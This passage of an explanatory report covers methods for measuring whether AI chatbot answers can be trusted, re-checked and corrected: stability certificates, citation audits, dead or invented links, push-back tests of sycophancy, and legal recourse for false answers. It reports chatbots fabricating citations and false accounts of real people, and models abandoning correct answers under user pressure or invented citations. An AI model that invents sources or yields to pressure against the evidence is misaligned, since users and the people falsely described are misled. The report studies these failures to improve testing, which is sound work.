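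Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on seven language models, using 100 questions covering 22 topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. The small Llama 3.1 8B received No Warrant on 81. To check the rewritten questions, 18 people classified a sample of 24, and the majority agreed with the intended tier on 23.

The researchers also asked 63 people to answer the 100 questions, with about 21 answers to each. They expected people to agree with each other more on questions where a recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation between agreement and warrant was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six, where it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59. It largely remained after they controlled for how long people took to answer, so it probably does not just reflect how hard the questions were.

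Another test used a separate set of 40 questions, each with an expected category. Subject experts wrote half of the questions, and the researchers wrote the rest, which experts reviewed. The certificate's average category rose in the expected order for all six models, and the trend was statistically significant for five. The certificate gave exactly the same category as the experts only 30 to 60 per cent of the time, so it is better at ranking recommendations than at assigning a single one to the right category.

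The certificate provides information beyond a model's reported confidence. Two models reported 100 per cent confidence in their advice on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their preference when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

One weakness is that a single reversal decides the category. A model that prefers the same option 97 per cent of the time has about a one-in-four chance of changing its answer at least once in ten repetitions, and therefore receiving No Warrant. More repetitions make failure more likely, so certificates are comparable only if they use the same number of repetitions. Vardi and Sedoc keep a count of reversals at each tier, and it would be useful for testers to report it.

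A more serious objection is that an answer can be wrong even if it never changes. If a model wrongly learned from its training data that two tablets are safe together, it may give that answer however the question is worded and whatever kind of patient it concerns. Vardi and Sedoc concede that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything. They suggest first testing a model on varied questions to see whether its certificates are all alike. This would detect a model whose answers never change, but could miss one that repeats a single false answer.

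The validation results only partly address this objection. People can share a mistake or disagree about a fact, so their agreement is an imperfect test of truth. Participants split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while two of the models received Strong Warrant for their answer. The 40 questions provide more direct evidence. Experts had named the better option in 30 of them, and in those cases every model with a certificate above No Warrant had recommended that option. This is encouraging, but 30 questions are too few to show how often a dangerous error would pass all four tiers.

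A tester could therefore try certificates on questions that have an answer key before using them on questions that don't. If answers with Strong Warrant were correct much more often than those with No Warrant, the certificate would be informative for similar questions. The tester should then collect the wrong answers that passed every tier and plant them in a test with users. If people who see a Strong Warrant label accept more of these errors than people who see no label, the certificate makes them less sensitive to the errors it cannot detect.

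## Measuring whether an answer can be re-checked

In the small study of ChatGPT users, most of those who recovered from a wrong answer had opened a source. A tester can measure whether users have that opportunity without measuring whether they take it. The important questions are whether an answer can be checked at all, how much effort the check takes, and whether the check would fail for the same reason as the answer. People seem to check rarely. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* mentions much lower click-through rates from AI search than from Google, and even Wikipedia's readers hardly ever open a reference.

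Suppose the patient's chatbot tells her that her two tablets are safe together. The answer may have no source. If it cites one, the link may not open, or the page may never have existed. The page may open but contain nothing about the combination. Or it may support the answer only because both contain the same mistake. Each of these failures needs its own measurement, since a system can do very well on one and badly on another.

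### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations support an answer:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations.

Every statement about the outside world needs support, however obvious it seems. Suppose an answer about the tablets contains 10 such statements and has 12 citations. If the citations fully support 7 of the statements, recall is 7 ÷ 10, or 70 per cent. If 9 of the citations support the statement they are attached to, precision is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent. Low recall leaves the patient with claims she cannot trace, while low precision wastes her time on pages that don't support the claims. A system could get high recall by citing every page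 on the web for every statement, but its precision would be very low.

Liu and colleagues count a citation that supports only part of a sentence as correct if the cited pages together support the whole sentence and no single page supports all of it. For example, if a sentence says that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol, and one page covers the heart and another the cholesterol, both citations are correct.

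Neither measure shows whether a statement is true, since a page can fully support a false one. Both also treat a page that contradicts the answer the same as one that never mentions the subject. Testers should count contradictions separately, because a patient who opens a page that contradicts the chatbot has found the error, while an irrelevant page doesn't help the patient check the answer.

### Links that open

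An early version of the medical audit *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* found in 2024 that models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40 to 70 per cent of the time. Web search removed much of this problem but not all of it. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and address. The researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original in its first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools got more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries wrong. Of the 200 citations from xAI's Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. Few people use chatbots this way, and the researchers ran each query only once, but the test shows how often the tools failed to lead a reader to an original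 that was easy to find.

Later that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports serious sourcing problems in a third of them. The rate varied widely by product. According to the full report by the BBC and EBU, 72 per cent of answers from Google's Gemini had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no direct link in 42 per cent of its answers, and it often attributed claims to a named broadcaster while linking to a different source or to none. The journalists had asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged this.

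*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on dead links. Rao and colleagues tested whether each cited link opened, and looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed. Across ten systems, 5 to 18 per cent of links did not open, and 3 to 13 per cent appeared to be invented. Rates also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0 per cent of links failed in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in health and medicine. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links conservative, but the estimates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

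The same paper suggests that developers can largely fix this failure. When three models could test their links with a program before finishing an answer, confirmed dead links fell below 1 per cent for each. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged.

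### Pages that support the claim

A working link to the wrong page is harder to detect automatically than a broken link. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge answers from four search engines to 1,450 queries each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Engines whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. With only four engines, the exact figure means little, but the result is a reason not to substitute user satisfaction for checking citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that engines which copied closely from a page cited it accurately but often included material that did not answer the question.

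*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of seven models on 800 medical questions. The system used, SourceCheckup, breaks each answer into statements and checks each one against the sources cited (Stanford HAI). An early version agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88 per cent of the time. About 30 per cent of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

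Based on those two figures, unsupported statements appear to cluster in particular answers. If each answer contained five statements and unsupported ones occurred at random, only about one answer in six would be fully supported, but more than half were. A patient who opens one citation and finds that it doesn't support the statement therefore has some reason to doubt the other citations in that answer.

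The 2026 audits show that cited sources often exist but do not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models wrote research reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the cited claims. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced support from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

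Some of these failures may come from the scoring. The researchers treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, and the AI judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. If longer searches produced reports with longer uncited passages, the scoring could also explain part of the fall.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar gap in biomedical research. Of 4,649 citations to real papers and records, 37.4 per cent supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported part of it, and 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong work. A second AI judge put the share pointing to the wrong work at 10.6 per cent. Wrong citations were not detectably more or less common in answers that were otherwise well grounded, so a reader can't infer from a good answer that its citations are right. *BizSage* (2026), a paper on a business research system, reports that one competing system invented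 almost no citations but drew about 40 per cent of its valid ones from unrelated fields.

These audits used different questions, judges and definitions of support, so their results don't show a trend. To learn whether citations are improving, a developer has to repeat the same audit on each new version.

### Eight citations and one press release

Suppose a chatbot says that a new drug causes fewer headaches than an old one, and cites eight pages. One is the maker's press release, one is a news agency's story about the release, four are newspaper reprints of that story, and two are health websites' summaries of the newspaper articles. Every link opens and every page supports the claim, so citation recall and precision are both perfect. But only the company has examined the data. If its press release is wrong, all eight pages are wrong. The other seven would repeat the claim whether or not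 it was true, so they add no evidence beyond the press release.

A tester counts origins instead of pages by following each page's credits for the claim back to someone who observed, measured or decided the matter. If a page credits nobody, the tester can compare dates and look for the same figures, quotations and odd phrases. Shared mistakes are especially good clues, because two people working separately seldom make the same one. The tester then groups the pages by origin and counts the groups, and in this example there is one. A ninth page reporting a hospital's own trial would add a second origin, and would be more useful evidence than fifty more newspaper reports from the first.

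AI assistants sometimes cite sources that aren't independent of the subject or of each other. When the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked Gemini what the chip company Nvidia was famous for, half the sources it cited came from Nvidia. Copilot answered a question about the 2026 World Cup using only pages from FIFA, which organises it. The Tow Center found tools citing copies of articles on Yahoo News instead of the originals, which can make one newspaper's report look like two.

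Whether a check is independent also depends on which error the user wants to catch. Opening the press release shows whether the chatbot misreported it, but not whether the company misreported its trial. Asking the same chatbot again is even weaker, because whatever caused the first mistake may also affect the second reply. Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking answers by rereading them, by consulting their own knowledge and gut feeling, or by asking the model more questions. A doctor's own knowledge is at least separate from the model.

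Search engines used to be a fairly independent check on chatbots, but they become less independent as AI systems write more of the pages they find. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of US news articles. Suppose that a page written by a person has a 5 per cent chance of repeating a given chatbot error, and a page written by AI has a 60 per cent chance. If AI wrote 9 per cent of the relevant pages, about 10 per cent of them would repeat the error. If AI wrote half, about 33 per cent would. A search engine can therefore become a worse check even if it ranks pages the same way. These error rates are invented, and news articles may be a poor guide to pages about medicines.

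### What a provenance record certifies

Provenance is the record of where a claim or file came from and what people or programs did to it. The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that supports C2PA computes a digital fingerprint of a photograph or other file, adds information about who or what produced the file, and signs the record cryptographically. Editing software can add signed entries for later changes. A reader's software can check the signatures and detect changes that the record does not account for.

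A valid record certifies the file's stated origin and edits, as far as the signer can be relied on, but not that its content is true. A drug company could validly sign a leaflet that contains a mistake, and a chatbot could misread a properly signed leaflet. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* points out that people can mislead with a genuine image by taking it out of context, and that AI-generated content is not necessarily untrustworthy. It also warns that detailed records of authorship could aid surveillance.

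Provenance records could still make it much easier to trace claims to a common origin. The same paper proposes that when one AI agent asks another for information, a standard log should include the question, the reply and its sources. A tester could then see that eight replies all came from one press release. Karnatak and colleagues would add that users need to understand both what a source is and why the system selected it.

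### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and many answers aren't worth it. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error in time to avoid the loss, and L the loss if nobody catches it. The check is worth at most

e × d × L.

With a 2 per cent error rate, an 80 per cent chance of catching the error and a loss of $500, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.80 × $500, or $8. If the patient values her time at $20 an hour, she should spend no more than 24 minutes on it. If the loss were $5, as it might be for a wrong opening time, the check would be worth 8 cents and she should go without checking. For a loss of $50,000, it would be worth $800.

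Under the rule, the value of a second check also depends on how independent it is of the first. If she makes the first check and finds nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls to about 0.4 per cent, so a second, equally good and independent check is worth about $1.60. It is worth nothing if it would miss exactly the errors that the first one missed. A second chatbot that catches only 40 per cent of errors would be worth up to $4 as a first check, which is enough to justify the minute it takes.

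False alarms reduce these values. If the check made her reject 2 per cent of correct answers, and each rejection cost $100 in needless appointments, the expected cost would be 0.98 × 0.02 × $100, or about $2. That would lower the check's value from $8 to about $6. If 10,000 people received the same answer, and one pharmacist could check and correct it for all of them, a check worth $8 to each person would be worth $80,000 in total. This is a strong argument for checking common answers centrally, even when no single user has enough reason to do it.

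Applying the rule requires an error rate for the kind of question being asked, and some people will reasonably refuse to put a price on a serious injury. The rule is most useful for showing when a check is too slow. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, models answered background questions for medical reviews within seconds, but evaluating and fact-checking the answers took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one dataset and 15 to 60 minutes in another.

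### When the source is open but the reader cannot judge it

The patient may open the right paper and find the sentence the chatbot relied on, but still be unable to check the answer because she doesn't know whether a study of 12 healthy young men applies to her. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what she intends to do. To judge whether it is adequate, she has to consider the study's design, date and participants, and the authority behind it. The paper adds that users may lack time, access to the database, fluency in the language or knowledge of the field.

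Even a simple source can be inadequate. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, it replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A reader could catch that error by checking the article's date, but would find it harder to spot an outdated method of measuring drug levels.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, considers what people need to check work they have delegated to an AI system and could not do themselves. He distinguishes reasons that someone else can read (legible), reasons that include what would overturn them (contestable), and reasons that can be checked against what the system does (verifiable). He had AI systems build a mobile app although he did not know the programming involved. He could verify that the app did what he wanted, but he could only read and challenge the technical reasons. The patient could do the same with an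 answer about her tablets, and ask a pharmacist about the pharmacology.

Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have changed it. If the answer "These tablets are safe together" adds "unless your kidney function is reduced", the patient knows which fact to check. His fuller format also records the options considered, the recommendation, the reason for it and the system's confidence. In a public software project that he maintains, a draft recommended switching a setting off by default. The written reason gave a collaborator something definite to check in the code. The collaborator found that the setting had been off since 2022, and the recommendation was withdrawn.

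A system may invent a plausible condition for its advice, so Lumbroso adds a test. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether the advice would change if one fact, such as the patient's kidney function, were different. The tester then asks the same version of the model the question with the original fact and with the changed one, each time in a new conversation without the record. If the record lists kidney function as a condition but the advice stays the same, kidney function may not have affected the advice. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the patient's home town. If that changes the advice, the record may have left out a reason, or the model may be unstable.

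Passing this test shows that the record predicts the model's advice, but the advice could still be wrong. Lumbroso presents his cases as illustrations and has not shown that such records improve decisions. Still, the method could give a novice a better question to take to an expert, which would make the expert's check quicker.

### Two indicators

The main indicator of re-checkability should be the share of claims that can actually be checked without relying on the AI. A tester samples claims from real answers and tests how far each one can be checked. The figures below are invented.

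| Test | Claims that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The answer has a source for the claim | 90 |
| The source opens without a subscription | 80 |
| The source settles the claim, by confirming or contradicting it | 50 |
| A source with a separate origin also settles it | 30 |

Here a user could detect misreporting in 50 claims, but an error in the source itself in only 30. The tester should look for the separate source beyond the chatbot's own citations, since the leaflet in the box counts even if the chatbot never mentions it. Claims that could cause serious harm need a separate score, because a developer could otherwise raise the share by adding well-sourced statements that nobody needs to check.

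The people who try to check the answers should resemble the system's users, because a pharmacist may quickly verify a claim that a patient can't. Some of the claims should be false, to test whether people reach the right verdict or merely feel that they have checked. If patients can't check a claim themselves but can get a reliable verdict from a pharmacist, asking a pharmacist counts as a working way to check it, and the recorded time should include the time needed to reach one.

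The other indicator is the median number of minutes a check takes, with failed checks included. Suppose users correctly check five claims in 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 minutes, and cannot settle another four within a 30-minute limit. The median of the successful checks is 4 minutes, but the median of all nine is 9. If more than half the checks fail, the tester can only report that the median exceeds 30 minutes. The tester can compare the median with the time the cost rule allows. If a check takes 40 minutes but is worth only 24 minutes of a user's time, most users will sensibly skip it. Developers can shorten checks by linking to the exact passage. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic already offers software developers a tool that does this for source documents.

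## Measuring recourse when an answer is wrong

Suppose the patient checks the chatbot's answer with her pharmacist, who says the two tablets are not safe together. She can stop taking one of them, but the chatbot may keep giving other people the same answer. Her recourse depends on whether she can get the chatbot to revise its answer, get the company behind it to correct the answer for everyone, and get compensation if the tablets have already made her ill.

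Recourse is fair to harmed users, and it also affects whether their dependence was warranted in the first place, because it gives the developer a financial reason to prevent errors. Suppose a serious error costs a user $500. A developer that must compensate every such user has a reason to spend up to $500 to prevent one error. If only one harmed user in 100 obtains compensation, each error costs the developer $5 on average. The developer would then lose money on a check that costs $50 for each error prevented, although each prevented error would save a user $500.

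An enforceable promise to pay can also help a novice judge a source. If a developer's system is wrong once in 1,000 answers, promising $500 for each error would cost the developer an average of 50 cents an answer. If the system were wrong once in 20 answers, the same promise would cost $25 an answer, which few developers could afford.

Correction protects later users more directly. If a false answer reaches 1,000 people a month, correcting it after one month instead of twelve spares 11,000 people.

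Recourse matters to warrant because warrant depends on how a source and the checks around it perform over many answers. It does not make any single answer truer. If two chatbots give the same false answer about the tablets, their users are equally misinformed, even if only one of them can sue. Recourse is still worth measuring after accuracy has been tested, because accuracy tests cover only certain questions and one version of the system, and recourse affects what happens to the errors they miss. It cannot replace an accuracy score, because a developer that nobody can sue may still be careful, and one that fears lawsuits may make its system refuse useful questions.

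### Contesting an answer

Most research on contesting AI concerns decisions that an organisation makes about someone, such as whether to pay a benefit. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework for systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their life, with a procedure that connects the people affected to the people in control. A poster of the same name (Alfrink, 2022) lists the features such a system needs: built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, a way to request intervention, and tools for scrutiny.

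Other researchers use the word more narrowly. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes letting experts interact with a system to improve its decisions from letting the people affected appeal those decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reports that most respondents to a discussion paper on Australia's AI ethics framework had appeals in mind.

An appeal is valuable because someone examines the grounds for it. A chatbot may seem easy to contest because a patient can argue with it at any hour and get a polite answer, but a sycophantic chatbot may withdraw its answer simply because she objected, and would have done so even if she had been wrong. Lumbroso similarly argues that when an agent doing delegated work learns what its supervisor will accept, it has learned about the supervisor rather than the task.

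### The push-back test

A push-back test can separate these cases. The tester asks questions that have an answer key, records which first answers are right, disputes all of them, and asks again. Two rates matter:

k = right answers abandoned ÷ right answers disputed

c = wrong answers corrected ÷ wrong answers disputed.

A contestable system has a high c and a low k. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) uses the term "correction selectivity" for the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. Tests of seven assistants showed that a system can readily change its answers without being selective.

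Researchers have often counted the two kinds of change together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" reversed 46 per cent of answers. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) reported that three chatbots were sycophantic in 58 per cent of cases. But in 44 per cent of all cases the chatbot changed a wrong answer to a right one, so about three-quarters of the changes counted as sycophantic were corrections. *FIGS* (2026) objects that such a total treats giving in to pressure and accepting a valid challenge as the same failure.

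Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both rates for small open models on multiple-choice questions. The challenge was always "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply of up to 96 tokens (perhaps 70 words) or up to 1,024 before giving a final answer.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Right answers abandoned (k) | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Change in accuracy (points) |
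|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, school science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

(The first and last changes could easily be due to chance.)

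The Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes when their replies had enough space for reasoning, so a test that allows only short replies can make a system look less contestable than it is. Testers also need to check the final answer rather than rely on an opening concession, because OLMo-2-7B began most of its replies by conceding to the user but usually kept its original answer when that answer was right.

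If r is the share of first answers that are right, disputing every answer changes accuracy by

(1 − r) × c − r × k.

Lee points out that push-back therefore helps only when r is below c ÷ (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the limit is 76 per cent. A chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time and had the same two rates would lose nearly 11 percentage points of accuracy, because it would have many more right answers to abandon. With the same c, it would avoid a loss only if it abandoned no more than about 2.3 per cent of its right answers.

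Real users dispute only some answers. In the track-record example, the patient disagreed with the chatbot on 320 of 1,000 questions, and the chatbot was right on 285 of those. If she disputed only those 320 answers, a chatbot with Qwen3-4B's rates would correct about 15 errors and abandon about 39 right answers. She would still end up with fewer right answers than if she had said nothing, unless she gave better evidence than her own disagreement.

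### Reasons and pressure

Newer tests show that frontier models differ widely in selectivity. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave six models arithmetic problems and then stated a fairly confident opposing opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, largely because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, and it made most of its changes without showing any working.

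Huang and Zhang also asked each question again without any objection. This control is necessary because models sometimes change their answers anyway. For Haiku 4.5, this background rate reached 26 per cent in some conditions. The wording of the objection also matters. On moral questions, an opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points, while a mild challenge that proposed no answer moved it by 5. The models that yielded most to opinions were generally not the ones that yielded most to mild challenges, so a tester should use both.

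A model can score low on sycophancy simply because it resists correction from any source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted a suggestion from the user and from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27 per cent of the trustworthy source's suggestions, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Half the suggestions were correct and half were wrong, so Opus 5 must have rejected many good corrections, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted nearly every bad one that came with a credible label.

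Attempts to remove sycophancy can also make a model less likely to correct its wrong answers. When Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B until it abandoned no right answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. A developer that reported only the first result could present a system that rarely corrects its errors as an improvement.

The tester should therefore dispute answers both with and without evidence. If the chatbot wrongly says the tablets are safe together, one challenge might be "I don't think that's right" and another might quote the leaflet. The chatbot should be much more likely to change its answer when the tester quotes the leaflet. If its answer is right, the tester can challenge it with an invented citation. Fanous and colleagues found that rebuttals with citations were the most likely to turn right answers into wrong ones.

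Even then, c and k are not perfectly comparable, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) mention this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* when explaining why unanimous wrong answers from simulated peers misled four small models more than unanimous right answers helped them. A low c on hard questions may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to reconsider. Supplying the evidence helps to separate the two.

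### Correction at the source

When a user gets a chatbot to correct a wrong answer, the correction usually applies only to that conversation. Unlike Wikipedia's readers, chatbot users cannot correct the source themselves and have to ask the developer to do it.

Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay, and organisations normally have a month to respond to a request. Because the right covers only information about identifiable living people, it would apply if a chatbot wrongly told others that the patient had kidney disease, but not if it made a false general statement about two drugs.

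The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has tested this right in complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date but could block answers to prompts containing his name, which would also block other information about him.

In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had given him a false account in which he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The account included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT had stopped repeating it once it could search the web for information about him, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model.

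A developer may not be able to correct a model the way someone corrects a database, by finding the false entry and replacing it. A language model can combine true details into a false account, so the story about Holmen may never have appeared in the training data, and there may be nothing to delete. Regulators have also differed over whether the model itself holds personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, and that people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that it depends on the model.

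A developer can still change the answers in several ways:

- A filter can block an answer, but it may miss a reworded question or suppress true information.
- A web search can supply the right facts, but only when the system runs the search and follows what it finds.
- An edit to the model's internal numbers can change one fact, but answers that depend on that fact may stay wrong.
- Retraining can make a broader improvement, but it costs more and may introduce new errors.

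The practical measure for users is how often the system repeats the false answer after it has been corrected. Testers should repeat the question with web search on and off, because a system that relies on search to correct the answer may repeat the error without it.

### Compensation and court orders

The case closest to the patient's is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. The tribunal also understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected both arguments, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in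 damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt had to show that he had reasonably relied on the answer. A legal remedy for a false answer can therefore depend on something close to warrant, and a company that tells users not to rely on its chatbot may weaken their claims. Moffatt also had an advantage over many chatbot users because he was a customer asking an airline about its own fares.

Defamation law protects the people a false answer is about. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts, a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the output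 had harmed him.

A German court took a different view of warnings in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. The publishers demanded that Google stop, received no adequate response, and obtained a temporary injunction (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*). Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally remove liability for it. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because none of the linked pages connected the publishers to scams. Google has contested the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

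The Munich court's reasoning is more persuasive for a summary that millions of people read than for one conversation with a sceptical journalist. Readers seldom open sources, so a link alone gives them little protection. But the Georgia court had a point about harm, since the only known reader of the false claim about Walters did not believe it.

It can be hard to find out who received a false answer. Conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over AI outputs that falsely accused him of serious crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's own AI generated a figure of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him. Google replied that the figure was unreliable, since Starbuck's whole case was that the AI made things up. In July 2026 the court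 let the case proceed, but at that stage it had to accept any allegation that was conceivably true. A company's records would be far better evidence of who received a false answer than its chatbot's output.

### What EU law adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

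The Act originally made this right applicable from 2 August 2026. An amending law, described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses that Article 86 covers, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, so its own date may be open to argument, but people probably cannot count on it before that date.

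Even then, the right would not help the patient with her tablets, because she asked a question and made her own decision, and no organisation decided anything about her. The right would be more relevant if an insurer used an AI system to set the price of her health cover. But it would give her only an explanation, and she would need another right to have the price changed.

The EU's new product liability directive may do more for someone who is injured. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, but generally has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's fare.

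It is unclear whether the EU's product liability directive applies to AI answers, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

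A developer could say that a false answer about tablets is information, like the horseradish column. The patient could reply that the software produces the answer itself, while a newspaper only carries what a person wrote. Her argument seems stronger for a system sold to check drug interactions, since a wrong result means the product has failed at its main task. Courts will have to decide the harder case of a general chatbot.

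### The pharmacist's position

If the pharmacist gave the same wrong advice, the patient could return with the leaflet and ask him to reconsider. He could correct her record and warn other patients who take both drugs. She could complain to his licensing body, which may be able to restrict or end his right to practise. If the advice injured her, she could sue him or his employer, and insurance would often cover the payment.

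A lawsuit is slow and expensive, however, and she might never discover that the advice caused her illness. Still, she knows who gave the advice, and he knows an error could end his career. Chatbots have no equivalent licence to lose, and their developers' liability for a false answer is much less certain.

The pharmacist may not remember everyone he advised, but a developer that keeps conversation logs could find many of the people who received a false answer and warn them. If the patient had already closed the chat and taken the tablets, this warning would be more useful to her than a correction for future users.

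### Four indicators

A tester can measure how a developer corrects wrong answers by reporting errors that experts have already confirmed. The reports should come from ordinary accounts, since a developer may respond much faster to a regulator or a journalist. The figures below are invented.

| Indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of reported errors corrected within 90 days | 60 of 100 |
| Median days to correction, counting uncorrected errors | 70 |
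| Share of corrected errors that recur within six months | 12 of 60 |
| Share of users who can reach a named party that answers | 30 of 100 |

An error counts as corrected only if the system now gives the right answer. Otherwise, a developer could score well by making the system refuse every question about the subject. The tester also needs a comparison group of confirmed errors that nobody reports, because new versions will fix some errors anyway. If 60 of 100 reported errors were corrected within 90 days, but so were 45 of 100 unreported ones, reporting accounted for only about 15 of the 60 corrections.

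Because a chatbot's answers vary, a few right answers may not show that anything has changed. If the false answer originally appeared 30 per cent of the time, an uncorrected chatbot would have only a 3 per cent chance of giving ten right answers in a row. If the false answer appeared 5 per cent of the time, that chance would be 60 per cent, and the tester would need about 70 right answers in a row to bring it down to 3 per cent. Testers should therefore record how often each error appears before they report it.

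To measure whether an error recurs, the tester asks the question again in different words, asks related questions, and repeats the test with each new version of the AI system. The tester should report results for dangerous errors separately, as in a planted-error test.

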